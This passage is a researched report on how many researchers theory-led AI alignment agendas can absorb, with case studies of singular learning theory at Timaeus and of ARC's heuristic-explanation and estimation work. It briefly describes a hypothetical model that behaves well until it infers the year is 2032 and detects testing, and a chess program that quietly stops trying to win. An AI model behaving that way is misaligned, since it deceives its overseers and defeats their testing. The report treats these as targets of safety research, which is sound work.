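# How Many Researchers the Empirical Arms of Alignment Theories Can Usefully Absorb

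## What it means for a research agenda to absorb more people

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. This is difficult because engineers do not write the rules that the finished system follows. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, consists of a very large set of numbers (its weights), which a training process adjusts until the network does well on examples. Engineers choose the examples and the training process, but they usually cannot read the resulting rules off the weights. They test the network, but tests cover only the cases somebody thought of.

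Most people who work on alignment try to improve current systems. They train a model, look for bad behavior, change the training and try again. A smaller number want a theory first. They ask, for instance, when good behavior on one set of inputs should carry over to another, and look for answers in statistics, computer science and physics. A handful of people began work on several of these theories, and engineers and scientists have since joined them to test the theories on neural networks.

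The theoretical core of a research agenda consists of its definitions, theorems and conjectures, and the people who develop them. Its empirical arm tests or applies the theory through experiments on neural networks. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, has both. A typical task for the core is to take two settings of a network's weights that fit the data equally well and prove which one an idealized learner will favor as the amount of data grows. The answer depends on the learning coefficient, a number that is lower for solutions that are simpler in a precise sense.

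One task for the empirical arm is to measure that number in an actual network. Timaeus, a research organization that applies singular learning theory to alignment, estimated it in small language models (networks that predict the next word of a text) during training. The estimates split training into stages, some with boundaries that weren't visible in the loss, the measure of error that engineers normally watch. The stages also matched particular patterns in the text, such as which word tends to follow which.

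Proving results takes a mathematician who knows the theory. Far more people can do the measurements, which involve training small models, writing a numerically stable estimator and running it many times. This is the basic reason to expect an empirical arm to grow where its theoretical core cannot. But somebody also has to decide which network is worth measuring and what result would be surprising, and those decisions draw on knowledge of the theory.

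### The next researcher

Absorptive capacity is the number of researchers an agenda can take on before one more adds little or nothing to its progress. If an agenda makes progress P(n) in a year with n researchers, one more adds P(n+1) − P(n), and absorptive capacity is roughly the n at which this difference gets close to zero.

Progress here means getting closer to knowing whether the theory is right and whether it helps with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Nobody has a unit for that, so nobody can plot the curve. The definition is still useful because it separates the average progress per member from the progress one more member would add. A team of eight with an excellent record has a high average, P(n)/n, but a ninth member might add nothing, since the team may be good partly because it is small. A newcomer can also reduce total progress by taking up more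 of a founder's time than the newcomer's work is worth.

An agenda's funding is separate from its capacity to absorb researchers, though people often conflate the two. A grant that covers ten salaries does not guarantee that the tenth researcher will find anything useful to do. Some agendas have room for people they cannot pay, and others are offered more money than they can turn into good research. The distinction matters most for a government program, meaning research that a state funds and directs toward a stated goal, through its own staff, grants or both. A state can multiply a small field's budget in a single decision, but it cannot multiply the number of experienced researchers that way.

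The number of applicants is no better a guide. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an essay on hiring in the wider field, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure based on its author's unpublished research. The essay puts the number of fellows graduating in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, yet it also reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Perhaps the selectors think too few applicants are good enough, or perhaps the programs lack supervisors for all their nominal places. Either way, a large number of applicants is weak evidence that there is work for all of them.

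### Four limits

Tacit understanding is unwritten knowledge of how to choose problems and interpret results. A new hire can read every paper in an agenda and still not know which experiments could count against the theory, or that a promising bump in a graph is an artifact of the estimator. People learn this by having an expert correct their choices over months, so experts' time is the scarce resource. A lead researcher is someone who can choose problems and judge results without the founders' help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agenda has three leads and each can guide four others. It can then use fifteen people, and a sixteenth would mostly wait for guidance. But if a quarter of the twelve juniors become leads within two years, the agenda will have six leads and room for thirty people in total. Tacit understanding may therefore limit how fast an agenda can grow much more than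 how large it can eventually get, provided that juniors do become leads.

A second obstacle is the difficulty of judging which results matter, which would remain even if founders could pass on everything they know. In some kinds of engineering, a manager with no feel for the subject can see from a score that version five beats version four. Alignment theories concern systems that mostly do not exist yet, so a clean experiment on a present-day network may be a step toward controlling a future one or only a curiosity, and experts who have worked on the theory for years can disagree about which. Extra staff will produce extra results, but unless somebody can sort them, results will accumulate faster than knowledge, and the most experienced people will spend their time reading them.

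Compute, the processor time that experiments use, is the most ordinary of the four limits. Thirty researchers who share enough for ten will spend much of their time waiting. How soon this happens depends on the size of the networks they study, since many small experiments run on a single machine, while work on large models can cost more than the salaries of the people doing it. A rich funder can mostly remove the shortage by buying more compute, which is not possible with tacit understanding. But companies that own frontier models often do not offer outsiders access to the models' inner workings at any price.

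Theory-led agendas also rely heavily on toy models, which are small networks or artificial tasks simple enough to analyze fully. A finding from a toy model transfers if it also holds in large models trained on real data. When findings don't transfer, the effect on hiring is easy to miss because toy models still provide plenty of work. Each new toy task is a project of the right size for a newcomer, with a clear result at the end and probably a paper. An agenda could take on dozens of people this way and learn a great deal about toy models. But if the findings don't transfer, the later projects add almost nothing to progress in the sense that matters here, however good they are as science. The obvious remedy is to check for transfer early, which requires compute and a few people with good judgment before it requires a large staff.

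### How large the theory-led agendas are now

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the newest survey that estimates how many people work on individual agendas. It defines AI safety as technical work intended to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects, a definition that covers alignment and some neighboring subjects. Its estimates are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one FTE.

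| Agenda | What its researchers are trying to do | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Get AI systems to produce outputs that come with a quantitative guarantee of meeting a formal safety specification | 10–100 |
| Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability (includes singular learning theory) | Detect and interpret structural changes inside networks during training | 10–50 |
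| Representation structure and geometry (includes Simplex, a research organization) | Find simple structure in the way networks represent what they have learned | 10–50 |
| Asymptotic guarantees (UK AI Security Institute) | Prove that a safety process would work if it had enough data, training time and network capacity | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations (Alignment Research Center) | Predict a network's behavior from its internals | 1–10 |
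| Natural abstractions | Explain how systems form concepts and when one system's concepts translate into another's | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AIs | 3 |

For comparison, Arb Research estimated that iterative alignment, the train-and-correct work that most companies do, has more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". It estimated 50 to 100 for sparse coding, a popular technique for breaking a network's internal activity into interpretable pieces. The review's *Methodology* page describes iterative alignment as "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". Because the work has no founder, its growth isn't limited by a founder's time. It also has no guiding theory, so someone at one company can improve a training method without asking anyone whether the change fits.

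The bottom four rows of the table come from the review's part on theory, and none exceeds ten people. The three larger agendas come from its parts on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks) and on building systems that are safe by construction. Acquiring an empirical arm may well be how a theory gets past ten people, but some of the gap comes from how the review groups its entries. The entry on *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* lists twelve papers and posts, and only about half have a visible connection to singular learning theory. The others include work by Katie Kang and colleagues on how language models learn to reason, which belongs to the same broad subject but has no evident tie to the theory. Singular learning theory has therefore not absorbed all of the 10 to 50 people counted under that entry. The entry on representations likewise includes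 several university groups alongside Simplex.

At the other end, the entry on *Heuristic explanations* covers something close to a single program with one aim, which is to find methods that predict properties of a network's outputs certifiably at least as accurately as running the network on a sample of inputs. An estimate of 1 to 10 there is much nearer to a headcount for one team.

The numbers are rough in other ways too. Arb Research's reviewers describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the subjects, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They explain how they gathered and sorted papers, but not how they arrived at the headcounts. They asked ten friends in the field to read the draft, then asked fifty technical researchers to look briefly at their own areas. Errors still got through. A commenter from AE Studio, which has its own entry, pointed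 out that three titles listed as the company's work did not exist, although the links went to real papers, and that the link to a critique of its work led to a placeholder address.

The estimates are still useful here because their order of magnitude matters most. The same person can appear under several agendas, so the sum of the rows may overstate the true total but can't understate it. If every upper figure in the table is correct, the seven agendas together employ at most 233 FTEs. On the essay's forecast, one year's fellowship graduates would outnumber them by about nine to one or more. Most of those fellows will go into other kinds of safety work, but the comparison suggests that even a small share of them could swamp these groups.

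The review's age is a minor concern. It covers the year to November 30, 2025, and suggests that the field grows by around 20% a year. Growth at that rate would have added about 16% by the end of September 2026, which is small compared with the width of a range of 10 to 50.

### What can serve as evidence

All the evidence on how many people a research agenda can absorb is indirect. Doubling the staff of one team, leaving an identical team alone and comparing them three years later would settle the question, but nobody has run that experiment.

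Team size over time is the easiest evidence to find. If an organization grows from three people to fifteen and keeps producing results that other researchers build on, it evidently had room for at least some of the twelve new people. A flat headcount is harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether the organization lacks money or its founder prefers a small team. Arb Research's surveys do not help much with trends because the team changes its categories from year to year, so the history has to come from the organizations themselves.

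Job advertisements are evidence about what an organization thinks it can teach. If a posting for experimental work requires only strong engineering, the organization expects to teach the theory on the job. If it requires years of the relevant mathematics, the organization probably doesn't expect to teach it, and fewer people qualify. Timaeus, in a notice for jobs starting in April 2025, sought a research lead as well as research scientists and engineers, at salaries from $70,000 to $140,000. An organization that advertises for a lead believes, or at least hopes, that someone from outside can learn to choose problems. But an advertisement shows only what the organization intends, and some posts go unfilled.

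Founders have the closest view of what holds their work back, but they also have to raise money. A founder who tells donors that funding is the bottleneck may be right, but would have a reason to say so even if it weren't true. An admission that they have money but nobody suitable to hire deserves more weight, because it could discourage donors.

The best evidence is what happened after an agenda received money. If a founder gets a large grant and the team is the same size two years later, something other than money was limiting its growth. If the team triples, lack of money was at least part of the problem, but a team three times the size doesn't necessarily make three times the progress, and a funder's spending deadline can cause a burst of hiring by itself. Resolution, a new organization that plans to have 40 to 80 staff, is set to try this kind of growth at several times the size of any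 of the bottom four agendas in the table.

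## Singular learning theory and the growth of Timaeus

Timaeus started in October 2023 with four people and about $145,000. According to its annual review (Timaeus, 2025), by February 2025 its staff had doubled to eight, with up to twelve expected soon, and its budget for the year was around $2.5 million, about seventeen times the starting amount.

Most of the people Timaeus has advertised for since then would work on the learning coefficient or on tools derived from it. A program now estimates this number. Daniel Murfet, the University of Melbourne mathematician who established the agenda, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 podcast interview, that when he first looked at the theory, finding the coefficient for a single model took roughly one doctoral student and some hard algebraic geometry.

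### Why different weights can give the same network

A common type of neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the products, replaces a negative total with zero, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. If you double the incoming weights and halve the outgoing one, the network's output doesn't change. Murfet considers such symmetries boring because every neuron of this type has them, whatever the network has learned.

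Other freedoms depend on the solution the network has found. Suppose a layer has four neurons but the data need only three, so the fourth has zero incoming weights and a zero outgoing weight. Changing only its incoming weights doesn't affect the network's output, because the zero outgoing weight blocks the neuron's signal. Changing only its outgoing weight has no effect either, because the neuron receives no input. Changing both does alter the output. On a graph with one kind of weight on each axis, the settings that leave the output unchanged form a cross, and the point where the two lines meet is a singularity. A network that needs all four neurons lacks this freedom, so the amount of freedom around a solution gives information about how simple that solution is.

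Textbook statistics mostly assumes that models are regular, meaning that each setting of the parameters gives a different probability distribution and any small change in the parameters changes the distribution. Neural networks violate both conditions, which makes them singular models. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students developed singular learning theory for such models over about twenty years, while few people outside their group paid attention.

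### What the learning coefficient measures

Take a setting of the weights, w\*, that has the lowest loss in its neighborhood. Some of the surrounding settings are almost as good, with a loss within a small tolerance ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this almost-as-good region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and λ is the learning coefficient at w\*. (Strictly it is the local learning coefficient, and the full formula has an extra logarithmic factor.)

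In a regular model with d parameters, the loss curves upward in every direction and the coefficient λ is d/2. In a singular model λ can be much smaller. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) compares two losses that each have two parameters. For w₁² + w₂² the coefficient is 1, which equals d/2, and for w₁²w₂⁴ it is 1/4. If you make the tolerance sixteen times stricter, the good region shrinks to a sixteenth of its size in the first case but only to half in the second. A solution with a lower coefficient is simpler in the sense that more of the neighboring settings are nearly as good.

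The coefficient matters because of what it does to an idealized Bayesian learner, one that spreads its belief over all possible weight settings and updates on n examples. Watanabe's free-energy formula says approximately how such a learner scores the region around w\*:

F_n ≈ nL_n(w\*) + λ log n

Here L_n(w\*) is the average loss on the examples and log is the natural logarithm. A region with a lower score gets more belief. The first term penalizes inaccuracy and grows in proportion to n, while the second penalizes complexity and grows far more slowly. A learner with little data therefore favors a simpler solution even if it makes more errors, then switches to a more complex and accurate one once it has seen enough examples.

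In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Zhongtian Chen, Edmund Lau and colleagues give numbers that show the switch in a tiny network that has to compress six features into two dimensions. One solution represents five of the features, with λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874. Another represents all six, with λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. For 100 examples, the formula gives scores of 39.1 and 44.0, so the five-feature solution wins. For 1,000 examples, it gives 117.1 and 106.9, so the six-feature solution wins. The crossover is near 445 examples, although the formula omits smaller terms that could move it, and Murfet has said that they aren't negligible in this network.

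Engineers instead train networks with gradient descent, which adjusts one set of weights step by step without keeping a probability distribution over possible weights. In the toy network, gradient descent seemed to make the same choices as the Bayesian learner. Nobody has shown that it does so in general, and Murfet doesn't expect the question to be settled soon.

### Estimating it, and what that costs

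Lau and colleagues derived an estimator from the formula:

λ̂ = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w\*)), with β = 1/log n

E[L_n(w)] is the average loss over random parameter settings near w\*, sampled so that settings with lower loss appear more often. With a million training examples, log n is about 13.8 and nβ is about 72,400. If the average loss of the nearby settings is 0.005 above the loss at w\*, λ̂ is about 362. A regular model with that coefficient would have 724 parameters. Because nβ is so large, an error of 0.001 in the average loss changes the estimate by 72.

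The random settings come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which is close to ordinary training. The program starts at w\* and takes a small batch of training examples. It computes which way to move the weights to reduce the loss, adds a pull back toward w\*, moves the weights a little in the combined direction, and adds some random noise. Then it records the loss and repeats with the next batch. At the end it discards the early steps, averages the remaining losses and subtracts the loss at w\*. The experimenter must choose the strength of the pull. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which applies the estimator to small networks that sort lists, describes this choice as a compromise, because the samples should cover the whole region around w\* without straying into a neighboring solution.

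Each sample takes about as much compute as one ordinary training step. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) used batches of 32 examples in tests on a small network. Timaeus reported that a few hundred samples in each of a handful of independent runs often give consistent results, even for large models. If that means 300 samples in each of four runs, one estimate takes 1,200 gradient steps, or 38,400 examples at that batch size. A curve through 100 checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) takes 120,000 steps, not counting discarded steps and failed attempts to find good settings. For a small model, that can be more compute than training took. But the measurements don't depend on each other, so a team with enough processors can run them all at once.

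The result is more trustworthy for some networks than for others. Furman and Lau tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear step inside each neuron, because a recent theorem by Miki Aoyagi gives the true coefficient for them. The estimates matched the theory in networks with up to 100 million parameters. No one has calculated the true value for any deep nonlinear network, including any language model. Murfet told Filan that the absolute values for language models are most likely wrong and that he puts more trust in how the values change during training. It is still an open problem why a sampler that uses so little compute works even in deep linear networks.

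### What the experiments found

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked the coefficient while training two small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other, with about 50,000, was trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its input and apply it to a new case. In both, plateaus in the estimated coefficient divided training into five stages.

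The language model learned which word or word fragment tends to follow which in its first 900 training steps. By step 6,500 it had learned common longer phrases and was using the position of words in the text. It then formed an induction circuit, a mechanism for continuing patterns from earlier in the same text. If "Lovelace" followed "Ada" once, a model with this circuit will predict "Lovelace" when "Ada" comes up again. Continuing a pattern this way is a simple case of in-context learning, where a model gets better at a task by using information in its input, with no change to its weights. The first part of the circuit formed from step 6,500 and the second by step 17,000.

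The smaller network first ignored its examples and made the best guess possible without them. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use them. Over the next 280,000 steps it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, while many weights in one of its layers fell to zero.

The team found no matching change in the fifth stage of either network. They saw similar stages when they repeated training from other random starting points, but they call the two networks case studies and don't claim that changes in the coefficient cause anything. The coefficient also fell during some stages. Under the theory, complexity usually rises as data accumulate, and no one has yet fully explained the falls.

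Follow-up work has mostly made the measurement more fine-grained. Murfet described preliminary results on GPT-2 Small, a language model with well over 100 million parameters, in which the stages looked broadly similar. In work that Timaeus summarized in early 2025, one team froze all the weights except those of a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) to measure the coefficient for that head alone. The heads became less alike during training, and some specialized in matching brackets or in computer code.

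Another 2025 paper came closer to testing the free-energy trade-off by training small transformers on varying numbers of regression tasks. The networks memorized the tasks when there were few and learned a general method when there were many. With an intermediate number, they learned the general method first and later switched to memorization. The measured complexity of the memorizing solution rose with the number of tasks, as it should if networks trade accuracy against complexity.

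Timaeus then moved on to susceptibilities, which measure how a network responds to small changes in its training data. *Patterning* (2026) uses them to connect data to internal structure. It also treats the learning coefficient as a target, since the coefficient determines which of several equally accurate algorithms a Bayesian learner prefers. Researchers could then use a tool for monitoring training to steer it as well.

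The boldest claim about scale is in the February 2025 review, where Timaeus said it had extended its methods to models with billions of parameters and that this had removed its main worries about feasibility. Timaeus named no models and gave no estimates. Consistent results from repeated sampling also don't prove that the results are correct, because a biased sampler can return the same wrong answer every time.

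| Claim | Largest system tested | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator finds the true coefficient | Deep linear networks, 100 million parameters | Accuracy in any deep nonlinear network |
| Changes in the coefficient accompany changes in what a network computes | Language model with 3 million parameters, with preliminary results on GPT-2 Small | Whether there is a causal link, and whether the pattern holds in frontier models |
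| Repeated sampling gives consistent estimates | Models with billions of parameters, by Timaeus's own account | Whether the consistent estimates are right |
| The measurements help make models safer | Projects under way in early 2025 | Whether they do |

The safety projects included one with the UK AI Security Institute on detecting whether a model passes a test by memorizing answers. Others were meant to predict how easily users could jailbreak a model. Timaeus hoped to show concrete improvements in frontier models within six to twelve months. In September 2025, a Timaeus job advertisement still listed jailbreak resistance as current research, in the same words as at the start of the year. Timaeus may have reused the text, but it did not announce any success.

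### Objections to the theory

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, published the best-known criticism, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, in November 2023. It focuses on how well networks generalize to inputs they have not seen, which alignment depends on.

His main argument is a counterexample, a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials and satisfies every assumption of the theory. Its parameters map to functions so awkwardly that a complicated polynomial gets a lower coefficient than a simple one, so the learner would generalize badly. If the theorems hold for this learner as well as for neural networks, they can't explain why neural networks generalize well. He also objected that the theorems describe the limit of infinite data.

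In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a defender of the theory thought it came close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than examples can generalize at all, but agreed that it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data. The theory does reduce the second problem to the narrower question of why networks trained on natural data end up with low coefficients. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that the coefficient already depends on how parameters map to functions, contrary to Skalse's claim that the theory ignores that map.

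Both sides made concessions. Skalse called his own polynomial example pathological and accepted that in neural networks a low coefficient almost certainly corresponds to simplicity. He also expected the theory to be useful for understanding sudden changes during training. The defender admitted that some popular accounts had led readers to think the theory explained more than it did. That left the stages of training, which the empirical arm studies, as the main reason to be interested in the theory.

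*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes a sharper version of the complaint about infinite data. Networks have so many parameters that the theory's approximation can be badly off with finite data, perhaps by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Defenders answer that only experiments can show how much data is enough, and that the free-energy formula worked surprisingly well with few examples in the six-feature toy network. How much data is enough for language models is an open question. Murfet's fallback is that the coefficient describes how the loss responds when the weights are perturbed, which would be informative even if the link to Bayesian learning failed.

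When Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later a co-founder of Timaeus, first asked Murfet whether the theory could help with alignment, Murfet said no. He now argues, roughly, that developers instill good behavior mainly through training data, but a network may learn other patterns in the data, such as arithmetic, more deeply because they explain a great many examples. When conditions change, the network might then keep its abilities and lose its good behavior. A tool that could tell deep structures from shallow ones would give some warning. Murfet told Filan that it was hard to say exactly how this would help. An engineer can check whether an estimate is stable, but deciding whether a stage in a 3-million-parameter model bears on this problem takes someone who can follow the whole argument.

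### Who did which work

When Timaeus launched, its core team was Hoogland as executive director, Stan van Wingerden for operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel for strategy. Murfet, the expert in the theory, stayed at his university. According to the launch announcement, AI safety as a whole was short of senior researchers and mentors.

Four months later Timaeus (2024) had six people, including two research assistants and a research lead, and reported that it too was short of senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects. It also wanted more compute, had money only until October, and paid well below the field's usual rates. A year later its finances were far better and it had eight people. Some of the new money must have gone into salaries and compute, and some was for future hiring, but an increase of two suggests that money had not been the only limit.

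The four posts that Timaeus advertised in early 2025 would have brought the team to twelve. The two research scientists would run experiments on models with anything from hundreds to billions of parameters, keep records and write up the results. The engineer would maintain the software and extend experiments to models with around 100 billion parameters. These three posts required only a bachelor's degree, plus strong mathematics for the scientists. The research lead would design new research directions and mentor the others, and needed a doctorate or equivalent experience and a record of running projects. None of the four posts required in-depth knowledge of singular learning theory, so Timaeus was evidently more willing to teach the theory than to teach someone how to run a research project.

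According to the contribution statement in the paper by Hoogland and colleagues, Murfet had the original idea of using the coefficient to split training into stages and coordinated the project. George Wang, one of the research assistants, led the coding and experiments for the language model. Hoogland led them for the regression model, so the executive director was still writing code in 2024. Susan Wei, a statistician, advised on the assumptions behind the estimator.

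The agenda's most useful tool came from people who had learned the theory close to Murfet but disagreed with him about what was feasible. He had been extremely pessimistic about ever measuring the coefficient in large networks, but Wei and Edmund Lau, his doctoral student, tried the low-compute sampler anyway, and it worked. Zach Furman, an independent researcher at the time of the launch, joined as a research assistant and shared the lead on the tests at 100 million parameters.

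Timaeus then released the estimator as a software package with introductory notebooks, which made some of the know-how available to outsiders. Murfet told Filan that people with a machine-learning background could apply it to more kinds of network, and that specialists in Bayesian sampling could investigate why it works. Fewer people have the mathematics to decide which uses of the estimator the theory permits. Only about three people with a strong background in geometry were working on the theory itself: Murfet, Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Zhongtian Chen. Murfet invited anyone interested to write to him so that he could suggest a problem suited to their background. This works well for a few dozen people but poorly for several hundred.

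By September 2025 van Wingerden had become director of engineering, and the engineer Timaeus was trying to hire would report to him. This relieved Murfet and Hoogland of some of the work of supervising newcomers. Research leads are harder to find or train. In early 2025 Timaeus advertised one lead post for every three others, and at that ratio a team of forty would need ten leads. Judging by its papers and advertisements, Timaeus found or trained perhaps three to five before it merged into Resolution in 2026.

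## Heuristic explanations at the Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, wants to calculate the probability that a given model does something catastrophic. Its researchers want to do this from the model's weights because they expect ordinary testing to miss the worst cases. No one can calculate this probability yet, but it would clearly matter for safety, whereas Timaeus has to work out what the network properties it measures mean for safety.

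In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Jacob Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could give it newspaper articles with changed dates, but a capable model might spot inconsistencies in them and work out that it was being tested.

### An explanation that nobody has to read

Suppose that three units inside such a network each check for a different sign that the year is 2032, and that the model misbehaves only when all three fire. Suppose also that each fires on one input in a thousand (the numbers are invented). If you run the model a million times, each unit will fire about a thousand times, but you will almost certainly never see all three fire at once. If you find the three units in the weights, you can multiply their probabilities to get an estimate of one in a billion. This assumes that the units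 fire independently. If they tend to fire together, the estimate is too low, and a better explanation would account for the correlation.

A heuristic explanation is an argument of this type. It gives an estimate without proof and assumes independence unless someone has pointed out a connection. ARC wants software to find such arguments automatically while a network trains. For a network with a trillion weights, Christiano hopes for an explanation of roughly a trillion numbers. No person could read it, but no one would need to if another program could use it to answer questions about the network.

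Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, describes the answers you would get about a chess program. If you asked for its probability of winning, the number would be lower in games where it wasn't trying to win, because the mechanism being explained includes whatever makes it stop trying. You would never get a report that it had stopped trying.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer, a physicist affiliated with ARC, explains how this could make a model safer. Software would monitor training and record new structure as it appeared in the weights. A second program, the estimator, would use this record as advice, along with a description of the likely inputs, to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate. ARC wants to monitor all of training because most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program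 so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its outputs. If a finished network were like that, analysis that started after training would be hopeless.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC adopted the more concrete goal of beating random sampling at predicting what networks do. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) credits this change with most of that year's progress, which it calls the fastest since 2022.

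The new goal is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. In its basic form, the conjecture is that for any network architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as random sampling, on average over random settings of the weights. For trained networks, whose weights are not random, the estimator is also given the advice collected during training.

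The baseline an estimator has to beat is sampling, which means running the network many times and counting how often the event occurs. If an event has probability p and you run the network N times, you expect to see it pN times, give or take about √(pN), so the relative error is about 1/√(pN). Getting that down to 10% requires pN = 100, which is 10⁸ runs for an event with a probability of one in a million. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist's account of a two-week visit, mentions 10⁻³⁰ as the sort of probability one might want to guarantee for a model with billions of users. Measuring that to within 10% would take 10³² runs.

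ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that behavior you haven't seen resembles behavior you have. Winer illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If you check 1,000 numbers and find 520 with +1 and 480 with −1, their total is 40. A sampler would divide by 1,000 and estimate 0.04. A mechanistic estimator would presume that the scores average zero and that one number's score is no evidence about another's. It would therefore count every unchecked number as zero and divide 40 by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.00000004.

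If the presumption is wrong, ARC's researchers expect there to be a reason, which someone could add to the estimator as advice. A single failure is therefore unlikely to refute the principle, since someone may still find the missing reason. Comparing the estimator with sampling is a stricter test, because anyone can check whether it reaches a given error with less compute.

### Results, from language models to very small networks

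ARC's language-model experiments came before the principle. In 2024, Hilton and Gabe Wu gave transformers with one to four layers and about a million parameters strings of tokens (words or word fragments) drawn independently at random. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model's top prediction for the next token was one particular token, such as "tree". They chose tokens for which this event had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method enough compute for about 100,000 runs.

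They ran the models a billion times to find the true probabilities. By the formula above, that is enough to measure a one-in-100,000 event to within about 1%, but they would expect to see a one-in-a-billion event only once.

Their best white-box method (one that uses the network's internals) splits the activity in the last hidden layer into two parts and assumes that the parts are independent. It can therefore combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other. This turns 100,000 runs into ten billion artificial combinations, and a sorting trick avoids having to check them one by one. The method beat plain sampling but lost to two versions of importance sampling, which chooses inputs that make the event more common and then corrects for that choice. Hilton classes these two as black-box methods, although they use gradients from inside the model.

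The team then moved to simpler networks and a stricter standard. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* deals with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of layers without a transformer's mechanism for moving information between parts of a text. The weights are random, as they are before training starts. The task is to estimate the network's average output over random inputs without running it.

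The method, cumulant propagation, tracks a probability distribution from layer to layer using cumulants, which are numbers that describe the distribution's shape. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third measures lopsidedness. In a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, every cumulant after the second is zero. The algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output.

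Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a typical error of ε. At a fixed depth, each run takes time proportional to n², where n is the number of neurons per layer, so the total time is proportional to n²/ε². For sufficiently small ε, ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so its advantage grows with width. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, it sometimes matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. It did even better on rare events. With the compute for N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N with a relative error below 30%, while sampling would usually have produced no examples of the event.

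These figures count operations, and the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because ARC hasn't optimized them for hardware. They also get worse quickly as networks get deeper. Most importantly, they don't yet work on trained networks. They start from a Gaussian approximation and track the most basic departures from it, but training can make particular, more complicated ones important. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimator after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

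A network's average output is easy to calculate, even after training, if the network has only one hidden layer (two layers of weights). Each hidden neuron then receives a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs, which is itself exactly Gaussian. A neuron whose incoming weights form a vector of length |w| has an average output of |w|/√(2π). Multiplying each neuron's average by its outgoing weight and adding the results gives the network's average output. This method fails with a second hidden layer because the sums arriving there are no longer Gaussian. Even with one hidden layer, it doesn't give the frequency with which the output crosses a rarely reached threshold.

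AlgZoo, ARC's collection of small trained networks, shows that even small networks are difficult to explain. AIcrowd's *problem setup* describes it as a set of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. One 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and picks out the second largest with about 95% accuracy. ARC has asked for a mechanistic estimate of that accuracy. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks in the exhaustive sense it wants, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

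A commenter there claimed to have done it, including calculating the exact accuracy of the 432-parameter network. The code is private, so outsiders can't check the claim. The claimed accuracy also exactly matches a sampling estimate, which would be odd for two independent calculations, since sampling always leaves some error.

| Networks | Size | Result | Distance from a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
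| Small language models | About 1 million parameters | White-box method beats plain sampling but loses to importance sampling | The method uses only the last hidden layer, and the inputs are random tokens |
| Random MLPs, four hidden layers | About 330,000 parameters | Sometimes matches sampling with under 1/100 of the operations | No learned structure, and results worsen with depth |
| Trained networks with two layers of weights | Any width | Exact formula for the average output on Gaussian inputs | Breaks down at the second hidden layer |
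| AlgZoo | Under 1,500 parameters | No explanation that meets ARC's standard | A model with a trillion parameters is over 600 million times larger |

### A contest that anyone can enter

A numerical target lets people contribute without first learning to judge results the way ARC's founders do. In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling, and AIcrowd encourages them to use language models.

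A program's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the compute budget it used, with a minimum share of 10%, and the lowest score wins. A tool counts the arithmetic operations so that faster hardware doesn't help. AIcrowd will decide the final ranking on networks the contestants have never seen.

| Round | Network | Operations allowed | Prizes | Leading methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
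| Warm-up, from May 28 | 256 wide, 8 layers | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None | ARC's own cumulant method, with small learned networks added |
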